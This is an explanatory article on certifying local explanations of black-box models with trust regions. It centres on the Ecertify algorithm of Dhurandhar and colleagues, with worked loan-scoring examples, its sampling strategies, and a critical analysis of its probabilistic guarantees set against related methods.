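# Trust regions for explanations: certifying local explanations by querying a black box

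## What is a trust region for an explanation?

A trust region for an explanation is the largest cube around an input within which a simple description of a machine-learning model keeps a chosen level of accuracy. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of models too complicated to read directly. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) posed the problem of finding this region using only queries to the model, and proposed an algorithm, Ecertify, that estimates it by sampling.

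### Black boxes and local explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model it bought from a vendor. Staff can enter an applicant's figures and get an estimated probability of repayment, but they cannot see the formula or the code. To them the model is a black box, a function g that they can observe only through its inputs and outputs.

One applicant, with above-average income and average debt, gets a score of 0.60 and asks why. The full function g may be far too complicated to serve as an answer, so staff run an explainer, a program that returns a simple function meant to imitate g near this one applicant. Measure income and debt in standard deviations from the average, so that the applicant has income 1 and debt 0, and suppose the explainer returns

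e = 0.50 + 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt

This is a local explanation. It gives 0.60 for the applicant, as the model does, and its weights are easy to read. Near this applicant, one unit of extra debt lowers the output twice as much as one unit of extra income raises it.

Two widely used explainers are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates altered versions of the input and queries the model on each. It then fits a linear function with few non-zero weights to the model's outputs, giving nearby points more weight than distant ones. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for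 this input and its average output. The average output plus these shares therefore equals the output for this input exactly. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies this property, called local accuracy, as one that distinguishes SHAP from the original LIME.

Neither method gives a distance within which its explanation holds. A LIME user sets a kernel width, which controls how fast a sample's weight falls with distance from the input, but this width affects the fit and does not measure where the fit holds. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the explanation is on the sampled points and showing the user the result. That estimate pools many points, so a close match near the input can hide a poor one further out. SHAP's exactness concerns a single point. The bank's formula might work for hundreds of other applicants, or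 it might fail for someone with slightly more debt, and the explainer's output looks the same in both cases.

### Fidelity and the formal problem

To find out how far the formula reaches, the bank can hold it fixed and try it on other people. Dhurandhar and colleagues score each trial by its fidelity:

f(x) = 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|

Here e is the explanation computed for the original input and applied to x unchanged, without rerunning the explainer. If the explanation is linear, this means putting the new applicant's figures into the old formula. SHAP returns shares rather than a formula, so in their experiments Dhurandhar and colleagues first convert the shares into an equivalent linear model.

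For a second applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.5, the formula gives 0.45. If the model returns 0.55, fidelity is 0.90. For a third applicant with income 1 and debt 2, the formula gives 0.20. If the model returns 0.50, fidelity is 0.70.

Whether 0.70 is good enough depends on a threshold θ, the lowest fidelity that the user accepts. The main experiments in the 2024 paper use a θ of 0.75, which makes the third applicant a violating point. This threshold is fairly lenient because it allows an error of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the formula gives 0.60, the model may return anything from 0.35 to 0.85. If the bank lends to everyone above 0.50, the explanation can meet the threshold even when it indicates a loan for an applicant the model would reject.

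Now let x₀ be the explained input and w a half-width, the distance from the centre of a cube to each face. The problem is to

maximise w, subject to f(x) ≥ θ for every x in the cube of half-width w centred on x₀

A point lies in the cube if each of its features is within w of the corresponding feature of x₀. The cube has one dimension per feature, so with two features it is a square. Dhurandhar and colleagues call a half-width w certified if the condition holds and violating if it does not.

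This is a worst-case criterion because the condition must hold at every point in the cube. One violating point disqualifies a cube, however well the formula does elsewhere in it. Any smaller cube inside a certified one also passes, and any larger cube containing a failing one also fails. The answer is therefore a single number, the size of the largest cube that passes, and a search can narrow it down from above and below.

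The cube also makes the choice of units matter, because the same half-width w applies to every feature. If the bank recorded income in dollars and debt as a fraction of income, a half-width of 0.1 would let income move by ten cents and the debt ratio by ten percentage points. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their approach could handle boxes with unequal sides, though this would require more bookkeeping.

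A case with one feature can be solved by hand. Let g(x) = x, let the explained input be 0, and let the explanation be e(x) = 0.75x, which has the right sign but too gentle a slope. Then

f(x) = 1 − |x − 0.75x| = 1 − 0.25|x|

With θ = 0.75, the condition f(x) ≥ 0.75 becomes 0.25|x| ≤ 0.25, or |x| ≤ 1. The trust region runs from −1 to 1, so its half-width w is 1. Raising θ to 0.9 reduces w to 0.4, because the allowed error falls from 0.25 to 0.1. Keeping θ at 0.75 and improving the explanation's slope to 0.9 increases w to 2.5. So w depends on both the quality of the explanation and the user's choice of θ, and is hard to interpret without knowing θ.

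Suppose instead that the explanation is the constant e(x) = 0, which is the model's output at the explained input. Fidelity becomes 1 − |x| and w drops to 0.25. This half-width is how far the input can move before the model's output shifts by more than 0.25. Finding such a distance is the problem of robustness certification, a field that developed around adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model). Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore describe robustness certification as the special case of their problem in which the explanation is a constant function.

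The tools of that field do not carry over directly, because many of them require access to the model's internals. Randomised smoothing needs only queries, but it certifies a smoothed version of the model, which averages the outputs over random noise added to the input. Dhurandhar and colleagues write that they know of no robustness method that certifies the original model from queries alone.

The term "trust region" has a different, older meaning in numerical optimisation. An optimiser builds a local approximation of the function it is minimising, takes a step within a certain radius, and then widens or narrows the radius according to how well the approximation predicted the effect of the step. The radius is a means of choosing the next step, whereas in the 2024 paper the region is itself the result, and the condition on it must hold at every point inside.

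### Why queries alone cannot settle the question

A cube of any positive size contains infinitely many points, and the bank can query only finitely many of them. A single violating point shows that the cube fails, but good answers at the queried points can't show that the whole cube passes.

Suppose the model in the one-feature example is still g(x) = x, except between 0.3 and 0.301, where it returns 1. In that sliver the explanation gives about 0.23, so fidelity is also about 0.23, and the true half-width falls from 1 to 0.3. If someone tests the interval from −1 to 1 with 1,000 uniformly random queries, each query has a 0.0005 chance of hitting the sliver. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9995 to the power 1,000, or about 61 per cent. The tester would then accept a region more than three times too wide.

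Choosing the query points more carefully does not remove the difficulty. For any finite set of points a tester checks, some other model matches g at all of them but violates the threshold somewhere in between. A procedure that uses only the outputs at those points cannot tell the two models apart. Abrupt changes also occur in ordinary models, such as the gradient-boosted trees in the paper's loan experiments, whose output is constant over boxes of inputs and jumps at their edges.

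*Auditing local explanations is hard* (2024) argues that an auditor working from a fixed set of data cannot verify how well the explanations match the model if the regions attached to the explanations contain too few data points.

A known limit on how fast g can change would rule out narrow slivers, but a bank with a purchased model seldom knows such a limit. Access to the model's internals would allow exact reasoning for some kinds of model. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead give up certainty and aim for a method that certifies a region correctly with a probability that is high and approaches one as the number of queries grows.

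### Where the question came from

Amit Dhurandhar, Dennis Wei and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy of IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, wrote *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* with Swagatam Haldar of the University of Tübingen in Germany. They posted the first version on 17 February 2024 and revised it on 21 February and 5 June. They presented it as a poster at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna, and it is on pages 10736 to 10764 of volume 235 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research.

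Dhurandhar and colleagues started from the complaint that local explanation methods generally don't guarantee how stable or widely applicable an explanation is, so users have to compute a new one for every input. They claim that a trust region has four benefits: it gives insight into the model's behaviour over a whole region, assures users that an explanation is stable, lets them reuse one explanation for many inputs instead of computing new ones, and provides a way to compare explainers.

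Wei and Dhurandhar had worked on a neighbouring question two years earlier. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked how far a model can depart from a reference model that people already regard as safe. The reference might be an established credit score or a small decision tree that experts have checked. The user also chooses a certification set, which should contain every input that the model might conceivably meet, however improbable. Writing g for the model, r for the reference, C for the set and D for a measure of difference, the quantity they wanted was the maximum deviation:

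the largest value of D(g(x), r(x)) over all x in C

They computed it differently for different kinds of model. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, called leaves, and gives one output per leaf, so for two trees they only had to compare the outputs of each pair of leaves that overlap within C. An additive model sums functions of single features, so its extremes can be found one feature at a time. Both calculations are exact. For tree ensembles, Wei and colleagues used a search that can be stopped at any time and still return an upper and a lower bound. For black boxes, they used bandit algorithms, which concentrate queries where large values seem likely. The error bounds for the bandit algorithms depend on assumptions about how smoothly the difference between the two models varies.

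One of their case studies, on mortgage approval, compared a reference model, a decision tree with eight leaves, with a more accurate additive model that was the candidate to replace it. The candidate's score exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants who had requested a preapproval but whose debt payments took up more than 52 per cent of their income. The tree gave them a low chance of approval, while the additive model put a large weight on the preapproval request. An expert might prefer the tree's score here, but in another case the candidate sensibly gave different scores to applicants whom the tree scored the same, so Wei and colleagues did not treat a large deviation as a fault in itself.

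In the 2022 problem, Wei and colleagues fixed a set and looked for the largest deviation over it, whereas in the 2024 problem, Dhurandhar and colleagues fixed the acceptable deviation and looked for the largest set. The 2024 problem uses the same maximum deviation, with the explanation in place of the reference, the absolute difference in place of D, and a cube of half-width w in place of C. In the one-feature example, the maximum deviation over the cube is 0.25w, and the trust region is the largest cube for which this is at most 1 − θ, or 0.25.

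The two papers differ more in purpose than in their formulas. The 2022 paper tests a model against a trusted reference, usually with full access to the model's structure and over a wide range of inputs. The 2024 paper tests an explanation against the model, starting from one input and using only queries. It does not cite the earlier paper, so they are linked only by two shared authors and a similar question.

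The 2022 paper did, however, identify the gap that a trust region addresses. Wei and colleagues considered whether a safety check could use an explanation in place of a complicated model. They reasoned that it could if someone could bound the explanation's error at every point of the certification set, because the model's deviation from the reference is at most that error plus the explanation's own deviation. They knew of no method for explaining an already trained model that provided such a bound. A trust region provides one, but only within a single cube and with high probability rather than certainty.

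## How does Ecertify search for the region?

To find the largest passing cube, Ecertify tests one cube, moves to a larger or smaller one depending on the result, and repeats. An outer search chooses each cube, and a sampling routine tests it by querying the model. The code is part of IBM's open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360, and the toolkit's catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *AIX360*, lists Ecertify as the only method under "Certifying local explanations".

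### Choosing the next cube

The user supplies the input, its explanation, the fidelity threshold θ, the query budget Q, the number of cubes to test (ten in the experiments) and the half-width of the first cube. Ecertify first checks fidelity at the input. If it is below θ, no cube can pass, and the algorithm returns −1.

Otherwise the outer search tracks the certified half-width, which is the largest that has passed so far, and a cap on the half-widths still worth testing. The certified half-width normally starts at 0, though a user who knows a limit on how fast the model's output can change may be able to start higher. The cap starts at infinity. After a pass, the tested half-width becomes the certified one, and the search next tests either double that value or the midpoint between it and the cap, whichever is smaller. After a violation, the search lowers the cap and tests the midpoint between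 the certified half-width and the new cap.

In the one-feature example, where g(x) = x, e(x) = 0.75x and the true half-width is 1, suppose the search first tests a half-width of 0.3. That passes, as does 0.6, but 1.2 fails. If the worst point found lies close to the edge, the cap becomes about 1.2, and the search tries 0.9, midway between 0.6 and 1.2. That passes, so the search tries 1.05, midway between 0.9 and 1.2. This fails and lowers the cap to about 1.05.

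The search would now try 0.975, but Dhurandhar and colleagues' implementation stops when the next candidate is less than 0.1/d above the certified half-width, where d is the number of features. The layer between the two then has so little volume that it is hard to find sample points in it. With one feature, the limit is 0.1 and the gap is 0.075, so the search ends and returns 0.9.

Each test covers only the shell between the certified cube and the candidate. The routine draws points from the larger cube and discards any that fall inside the smaller one before querying the model. This avoids a smaller share of queries as the number of features grows. When the half-width doubles, the certified cube fills a quarter of the new one with two features, but less than 0.1 per cent with ten. The search never goes back to a cube it has passed, so if a test misses a violating point, every later answer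 includes that point.

### How a violation lowers the cap

When a test fails, the sampling routine returns the violating point with the lowest fidelity among those it compared. The outer search measures how far this point is from the explained input along each feature, and sets the cap to the smallest of these distances that is greater than the certified half-width.

In the bank example, the explained applicant has income 1 and debt 0. Suppose the search has certified nothing yet and finds a violating applicant with income 1.1 and debt 2, for whom the formula gives 0.21 and the model returns 0.50. The two applicants differ by 0.1 in income and 2 in debt, so the search lowers the cap to 0.1. But the violation rules out only cubes with a half-width of 2 or more, because the violating applicant lies outside all smaller ones. If the search had already certified a half-width of 0.5, it would have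 ignored the income difference of 0.1 and set the cap to 2.

So the evidence supports using the largest distance as the cap. Using the smallest is a heuristic that can discard good cubes, and the search cannot recover them because later violations can only lower the cap further. Dhurandhar and colleagues chose the smallest distance after comparing it with the alternatives on a synthetic function, and that comparison matters a good deal for interpreting their main results.

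### Three ways to sample a shell

The simplest strategy, unif, draws Q points uniformly at random from the shell and queries the model at each. The shell passes if the lowest fidelity found is at least θ.

In each round, the second strategy, unifI (uniform incremental), draws some prototypes uniformly from the shell, then samples further points around each prototype from a Gaussian distribution and queries those. The Gaussian's standard deviation along each feature is the thickness of the shell divided by d, the number of features. Dhurandhar and colleagues divide by d because a point is inside the cube only if all its features are within range, and with many features a wide Gaussian would put most points outside it.

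For Q = 1,000, the base-2 logarithm of Q is about 9.97. The algorithm rounds this down to get 9 rounds, and divides Q by the unrounded value to get about 100 queries per round. The first round has 2 prototypes with 50 queries each, the second has 4 with 25 each, and the third has 8 with 12 each. The number of prototypes keeps doubling up to a maximum of 100, with one query each. Later rounds therefore cover more places with fewer queries at each. If any round finds a violation, the test ends there.

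The third strategy, adaptI (adaptive incremental), also draws fresh prototypes in each round, but spends more queries on the ones that look worst for the explanation. It splits the round into stages. After each stage it keeps the half of the prototypes around which it found the lowest fidelities, and divides the next stage's queries among them. With Q = 1,000, the number of prototypes rises from 2 to 16 over the first four rounds and then stays at 16. A round with 16 prototypes goes as follows:

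| Stage | Prototypes | Queries around each | Queries in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 |

A prototype that reaches the last stage gets 22 queries in total, and one that is eliminated after the first stage gets 1. Because of rounding, the round uses 88 queries rather than 100. Over all nine rounds, a shell that passes uses 822 queries under adaptI and 852 under unifI, compared with 1,000 under unif. A shell that fails can use far fewer under the two incremental strategies, since they stop at the first round or stage in which they find a violation. The budget applies to each cube, so a search over ten cubes can use up to 10,000 queries at this setting.

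Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate the strategies on a two-feature problem where fidelity is lowest at two opposite corners of the square. The unif strategy spreads its queries evenly over the square, while adaptI concentrates them near those two corners. Concentrating queries helps if low fidelity at one point is a sign of even lower fidelity nearby.

### A test with a known answer

To check whether the search finds the right half-width, Dhurandhar and colleagues built a function for which they could work it out. The explained input is the origin. Near it, the model's output is the sum of the features, and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum:

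g(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d

e(x) = 0.75 (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)

Here the sum replaces x in the one-feature example, so at a θ of 0.75 a point violates the threshold if the sum is above 1 or below −1. In a cube of half-width w, the sum reaches its maximum of dw at the corner where every feature equals w. The cube passes only if dw ≤ 1, so the true half-width is 1/d.

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared their three strategies with ZO+, which they adapted from an existing optimisation toolbox because the explainability literature had no method for this problem. ZO+ is a zeroth-order optimiser, so it looks for the minimum of a function using only the function's values and no gradients. Ecertify's outer search calls it in place of a sampling strategy to look for the point of lowest fidelity.

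With 10,000 features, the true half-width is 0.0001, which is 10 in the table's units of 10⁻⁵. The table shows the average half-width over ten runs and the time taken at the largest budget.

| Queries per cube | unif | unifI | adaptI | ZO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 600 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Time at 10,000 | 4.8 s | 113 s | 88 s | 4,385 s |

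All four methods come within about 11 per cent of the true value. At the largest budget, adaptI is 50 times faster than ZO+, and unif is about 900 times faster. At smaller budgets, ZO+ returns cubes that are far too wide, while the sampling strategies avoid overestimating the width. Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that unif is sufficient for up to about 100 features, unifI is preferable at around 1,000, and adaptI is best at 10,000.

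With ten features, ZO+ returned the correct value of 0.1 in 0.125 seconds, using 100 queries per cube. Unif needed 10,000 queries per cube and 0.36 seconds to average 0.1, and its answers still varied from run to run, with a standard error of 0.016.

The appendix repeats the experiment with the explanation's slope and θ both set to 0.9, and again with both set to 0.5. The results are similar, as expected, because only the scale of the error changes. With a slope of 0.9, for example, the error is 0.1 times the size of the sum and the allowed error is 0.1, so a point still violates the threshold only when the sum is outside the range from −1 to 1. The extra runs therefore do not show how well the search would work on another kind of function.

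### Where the accuracy comes from

Unif does surprisingly well with 10,000 features, given that violations of this function are extremely hard to find at random. A calculation that is not in the paper shows how hard.

In a uniform sample from the cube with the true half-width, 1/d, each feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the features mostly cancel when added up. Each has variance 1/(3d²), so the sum has variance 1/(3d) and standard deviation 1/√(3d), or about 0.006 when d is 10,000. A violation needs a sum above 1 or below −1, which is more than 170 standard deviations away. By the normal approximation, 10,000 uniform samples should include about one violation when the half-width is about 0.0045, which is 45 times the true half-width.

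Prototypes do not help much here. With this many features, the Gaussian around each prototype is so narrow that all the points in a cluster have nearly the same sum, and so nearly the same fidelity. Also, adaptI chooses among its prototypes but never moves them towards the corner where the violations are.

So the samples cannot be what locates the boundary at 1/d. The likely source is the rule for lowering the cap. Suppose the search starts with a cube of half-width 1. At that size the sum has a standard deviation of about 58, so nearly every sample is a violation and the first test fails. The violating point's distances from the origin are roughly 10,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cap becomes the smallest of them. The chance that all d numbers exceed some value t is (1 − t) to the power d. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the average of the smallest number:

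1/(d + 1)

This is almost exactly the true half-width, but it has nothing to do with fidelity, because any function that fails at half-width 1 for most random points would give the same cap.

If we follow the search by hand from a cap of 10 × 10⁻⁵, it tests 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 (all × 10⁻⁵). All three pass, since random samples cannot find violations in cubes this small. The next step would be smaller than 0.1/d, so the search stops and returns 8.75 × 10⁻⁵. The reported values for the three sampling strategies are 8.9, 9.1 and 9.4 (all × 10⁻⁵).

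Whether this happened depends on the starting half-width, which the paper does not state. A start at 1 would fit the results for one feature, where every method returned exactly 1 at every budget, even with ten queries per cube. It would also fit the variation in unif's answers with 100 features. The smallest of 100 such numbers varies enough to give a standard error of about 0.003 over ten runs, and the reported values for unif are between 0.003 and 0.005. With 100 or more queries, unifI and adaptI varied less, by 0.001 to 0.002, so the calculation may not fully explain their results. At 10,000 features, the paper's standard errors cannot be used to check this because they all round to zero at three decimal places. The rounding also leaves little basis for ranking adaptI (9.4) above unif (8.9).

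The comparison of rules for the cap supports the same conclusion. Dhurandhar and colleagues replaced the smallest distance with the mean or the largest one, for up to 2,000 features. With about ten features, the choice made almost no difference. With more, the smallest distance gave half-widths slightly below the true value, while the other two gave half-widths that were too large. The search overshot because its samples missed violations in cubes that were too wide. Dhurandhar and colleagues attribute the overshoot to an overly optimistic cap, but a high cap does no harm if later tests find the violations beneath it. Using the smallest distance avoids the overshoot only because it makes the search skip those cubes.

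If the explanation is right, the result should change with the starting half-width. Starting at 0.5 with 10,000 features would halve the average cap and lower the result to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Starting below the true value, for example at 5 × 10⁻⁵, would be worse because unif would pass one cube after another as the half-width doubled. By the normal approximation, it would almost certainly still pass the cube at 0.0032, even with 10,000 queries per cube. The search never revisits a cube it has passed, so it would return a region at least 32 times too wide.

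Even starting at a half-width of 1 gives the right answer only on average. The first cap would be above 1/d in about 37 per cent of runs and above 2/d in about 14 per cent, and the later tests would not correct it. Someone using Ecertify on a model with many features can check for this by running the search from several starting half-widths. If the answer changes with the starting half-width, the samples are missing the edge of the region.

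## What does the probabilistic guarantee promise?

A cube that passes Ecertify's tests may still contain violating points that it did not sample. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of this. The limit tightens as the query budget grows, but it also depends on a property of the model that the user does not know.

### The promise

The lowest fidelity among the sampled points (the observed minimum) cannot be below the lowest fidelity anywhere in the cube (the true minimum). A test therefore never fails a cube that meets the threshold, but it can pass one whose true minimum is below the threshold.

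The guarantee has a margin ε and a probability p:

P(observed minimum − true minimum ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − p

Suppose θ is 0.75, ε is 0.01, and a cube's true minimum is below 0.74. The cube passes only if the observed minimum is at least 0.75, which is more than 0.01 above the true minimum, and the chance of that is at most p. If the true minimum is between 0.74 and 0.75, the cube still violates the threshold, but the guarantee does not cover it.

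The user can choose ε, but p then follows from the model and the number of queries. For uniform sampling, the derivation takes three steps. Let F be the chance that one random point has a fidelity within ε of the true minimum. The chance that a single query misses all such points is 1 − F, and the chance that Q independent queries all miss them is (1 − F) to the power Q. Since 1 − F is never more than exp(−F),

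P(observed minimum − true minimum ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−Q·F)

In the earlier example of a model with a narrow sliver of wrong outputs, F is 0.0005. With 1,000 queries, the bound is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 per cent, which leaves the 61 per cent chance of a miss calculated there. With 10,000 queries, it rises to 99.3 per cent. For a given number of queries, the bound depends only on the sliver's width, however badly the explanation fails inside it.

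Ecertify builds its final cube from several shells, each of which passed its own test. Finding a near-minimum point in any one shell would have revealed the problem, so the full theorem uses the shell that gives the highest bound.

The bound for unifI replaces F with the chance that a point drawn around the best prototype comes within ε of the true minimum. It multiplies this chance by the number of queries around that prototype, which is at most 50 when Q is 1,000. This bound is therefore better than unif's only if sampling near the best prototype is at least 20 times as likely to succeed as sampling uniformly. The bound for adaptI has the same form, but in a round with 16 prototypes the best one gets 22 queries instead of the 6 it gets under unifI. The derivation assumes that each elimination keeps the best prototype, even though the first elimination in such a round is based on one query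 per prototype.

All three bounds approach 1 as Q grows, unless F is zero. F is zero only if the near-minimum points fill no volume, for example if the model behaves anomalously at just one isolated point.

### Estimating the unknown chance

Calculating a numerical value for the guarantee requires F, which Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate by applying kernel density estimation to the fidelities that the search has already collected. This method places a small smooth bump at each observed value and adds up the bumps to estimate the distribution. The calculation is quick because fidelity is a single number, however many features the model has.

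F also depends on the true minimum, which is also unknown. Dhurandhar and colleagues substitute either the observed minimum, which makes the bound too optimistic, or θ, which they describe as conservative. But θ is conservative only if the true minimum is at least θ, meaning the cube meets the threshold. If Ecertify has wrongly passed the cube, the true minimum is below θ, so using θ also overstates F.

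The synthetic function from the previous section is simple enough to check these estimates, because F has an exact formula. In the cube with the true half-width, 1/d, fidelity reaches its minimum of 0.75 at two opposite corners. With ε = 0.01, a point is close enough if the sum of its features is at least 0.96 or at most −0.96. For up to 50 features, these points fill two small corner pieces, each with volume 0.04^d/d!. Dividing by the volume of the cube, (2/d)^d, gives

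F = 2 × (0.02d)^d / d!

F is 0.04 with one feature and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ with ten. The table compares the resulting bounds for unif with the paper's estimates for which Dhurandhar and colleagues supplied the true minimum.

| Features | Queries | Bound from exact F | Paper's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.457 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 |
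| 10 | 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.461 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.000 |

The estimates are too low with one feature at small budgets, and far too high with ten features. It would take about 12 trillion uniform queries to have an even chance of coming within 0.01 of the true minimum, yet the paper reports near-certainty with 1,000. Testing a shell instead of the whole cube would raise F by a factor of about 1.5 at most.

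The paper's estimates also hardly change with the number of features. With 100 queries, they range from 0.449 to 0.466 for unif and from 0.962 to 0.972 for adaptI as the number of features increases from one to 10,000. The corresponding estimates for an ImageNet photograph explained with LIME are 0.483 and 0.967. But the exact F of the synthetic function falls by a factor of almost a trillion between one feature and ten.

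With ten features and a margin of 0.01, unif therefore offers essentially no protection. A cube 4 per cent too wide has a true minimum of 0.74 and would pass almost every time. Larger errors are much easier to catch. If the cube has twice the true half-width, about 0.5 per cent of its volume violates the threshold, and 1,000 uniform queries would find a violation in more than 99 per cent of tests.

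Dhurandhar and colleagues warn that a reported half-width may differ from the true one and suggest averaging several runs or using more queries. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it doesn't help if every run misses the same corner.

### The extreme-value alternative

A second estimate avoids F by using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. It looks at the gap between the two lowest observed fidelities. A small gap suggests that the samples have nearly reached the minimum. As the number of queries goes to infinity,

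P(observed minimum − true minimum ≤ ε) = (1 + gap/ε)^(−κ)

Dhurandhar and colleagues set the exponent κ to d/2, following earlier work by the statistician Laurens de Haan. If the gap is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 0.95 with one feature and 0.62 with ten. The table shows their results on the synthetic function with 10,000 queries. For unifI they used a variant that draws its points independently, as the formula requires.

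| Features | unif | unifI variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.558 |
| 1,000 | 0.109 | 0.484 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.515 |

These estimates fall as features are added, but at ten features 0.317 is still far above the exact value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. One reason is that the exponent κ was set to d/2, which suits a smooth minimum inside the region, where fidelity rises with the square of the distance. On the synthetic function, the minimum is at a corner and fidelity rises linearly with distance, so F is proportional to ε^d and κ should be d. That change would square the estimate, reducing it from 0.317 to about 0.10. The remaining gap is unsurprising because the formula holds only in the limit of many queries, and 10,000 is very few when F is 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

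### Guaranteeing most of the region

A user can avoid F altogether by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) guarantees a region's purity, the share of its volume in which the explanation is accurate enough. Its test draws points uniformly from the region and accepts the region only if the explanation is accurate enough at every point drawn.

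If the purity is below ρ, each point is clean with a probability below ρ, and M points are all clean with a probability below ρ^M. To keep this below a chosen error rate δ, the test needs

M = log δ / log ρ, rounded up

For 99 per cent purity with 99 per cent confidence, M is 459, whatever the model or number of features. For 99.9 per cent purity at the same confidence, M is 4,603.

The same reasoning applies to Ecertify with unif, although the paper does not use it. A shell that is less than 99.3 per cent pure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of passing 1,000 uniform queries. Over a search of ten cubes, the chance that any such shell passes is at most 1 per cent. The user can therefore be 99 per cent confident, without estimating anything, that every shell that passed is at least 99.3 per cent pure.

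Purity is a much weaker promise than the definition of a trust region makes. The interval with the sliver is 99.95 per cent pure, so it should pass. On the synthetic function with 10,000 features, a cube 45 times too wide is about 99.99 per cent pure. A cube can also have high purity despite errors close to the explained input, because in many dimensions almost all of a cube's volume is near its surface. With 30 features, an inner cube half as wide holds about a billionth of the volume, so the explanation could fail everywhere in it without noticeably lowering the purity. Ecertify's separate tests of smaller cubes give some protection against this.

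Havasi and colleagues search for boxes that can have sides of different lengths and need not be centred on the input. They start with the range of each feature on its own, combine features step by step, and run the purity test on each candidate. If a box fails, they shrink it and test again. Each repetition gives a bad box another chance to pass by luck, so they make each test stricter than the last to keep the sum of the error rates to no more than δ. When they asked for 99 per cent purity, they usually measured about 99.99 per cent. For linear explanations, the search took about 16,000 model evaluations on a dataset with four features and 245,000 on one with 30.

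They also used the boxes to check for misleading explanations. They took a linear explanation that gave one feature no weight and compared its boxes for two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the box was much narrower along that feature for the model that used it.

The method is not guaranteed to find the largest box, and the paper proves that no method can always do so with few queries. The proof uses a basic model and many variants of it. In each variant, the explanation is also accurate in one extra block of inputs, which makes a larger box possible. There is one block for every way of choosing half of the features, and the blocks do not overlap, so each query can check only one. With ten features there are 252 blocks, but with 30 there are about 155 million, and a search has to check half of them on average.

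This obstacle comes from choosing the sides of the box separately. Ecertify searches for a cube, which has only one size to choose, so the result does not apply to it directly. The result would matter if Ecertify were extended to boxes with unequal sides, as Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest.

### Certainty without queries

If the user knows how fast the model's output can change, some cube is certain to pass before any query. A model is Lipschitz with constant l if moving the input a distance r changes the output by at most l·r. Suppose that the explanation is linear with weights α and matches the model exactly at the explained input x₀. At any other point x,

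|g(x) − e(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(x₀)| + |e(x₀) − e(x)| ≤ (l + ‖α‖) × distance from x₀ to x

Here ‖α‖ is the length of the weight vector. The error therefore stays within the allowed 1 − θ up to a distance of (1 − θ)/(l + ‖α‖). The corners of a cube are √d times as far from the centre as its faces, so the certain half-width is

w = (1 − θ) / (√d × (l + ‖α‖))

On the synthetic function, l is √d near the input and ‖α‖ is 0.75√d. With θ = 0.75, the certain half-width is 0.25/(1.75d), or about 0.14/d, which is a seventh of the true value.

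The loss comes from adding the two changes together, as if the model and the explanation might move in opposite directions. A good explanation moves with the model, but the formula does not account for this. Here it even gives a larger certain half-width, 0.25/d, for a worse explanation that is constant and so has no weights. A limit on how fast the difference g − e can change would avoid the problem. On this function that limit is 0.25√d, which gives exactly 1/d.

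Ecertify's search can start from this cube instead of from zero, though not for gradient-boosted trees, whose jumps rule out a finite Lipschitz constant.

Dhurandhar and colleagues describe one other case in which a search could end with certainty. The model must consist of a known number of linear pieces, and fidelity must be measured differently, by comparing the explanation's weights with the slope of the piece at each point. Each piece then has a single fidelity value. Once the search has found as many different values as there are pieces, and all of them are at least θ, the explanation is good enough everywhere.

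### Which inputs the guarantee covers

A cube contains every combination of feature values within its range, including combinations that no real input has. For the bank, it might include an applicant with no open accounts but a large balance on open accounts. A violation at such a point can make the trust region smaller than it needs to be for real applicants. Purity, however, can overstate how well the explanation holds for real applicants, because they may be concentrated in the 1 per cent of the volume where it fails.

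Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching in a latent space as a first step towards more realistic samples. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns such a space by compressing each input into a few numbers and reconstructing the input from them. A cube in this space corresponds to a less regular region of inputs, which may follow the real data more closely. But the user could no longer describe the region by giving a range for each feature, and how realistic the samples were would depend on how well the autoencoder had learned the data.

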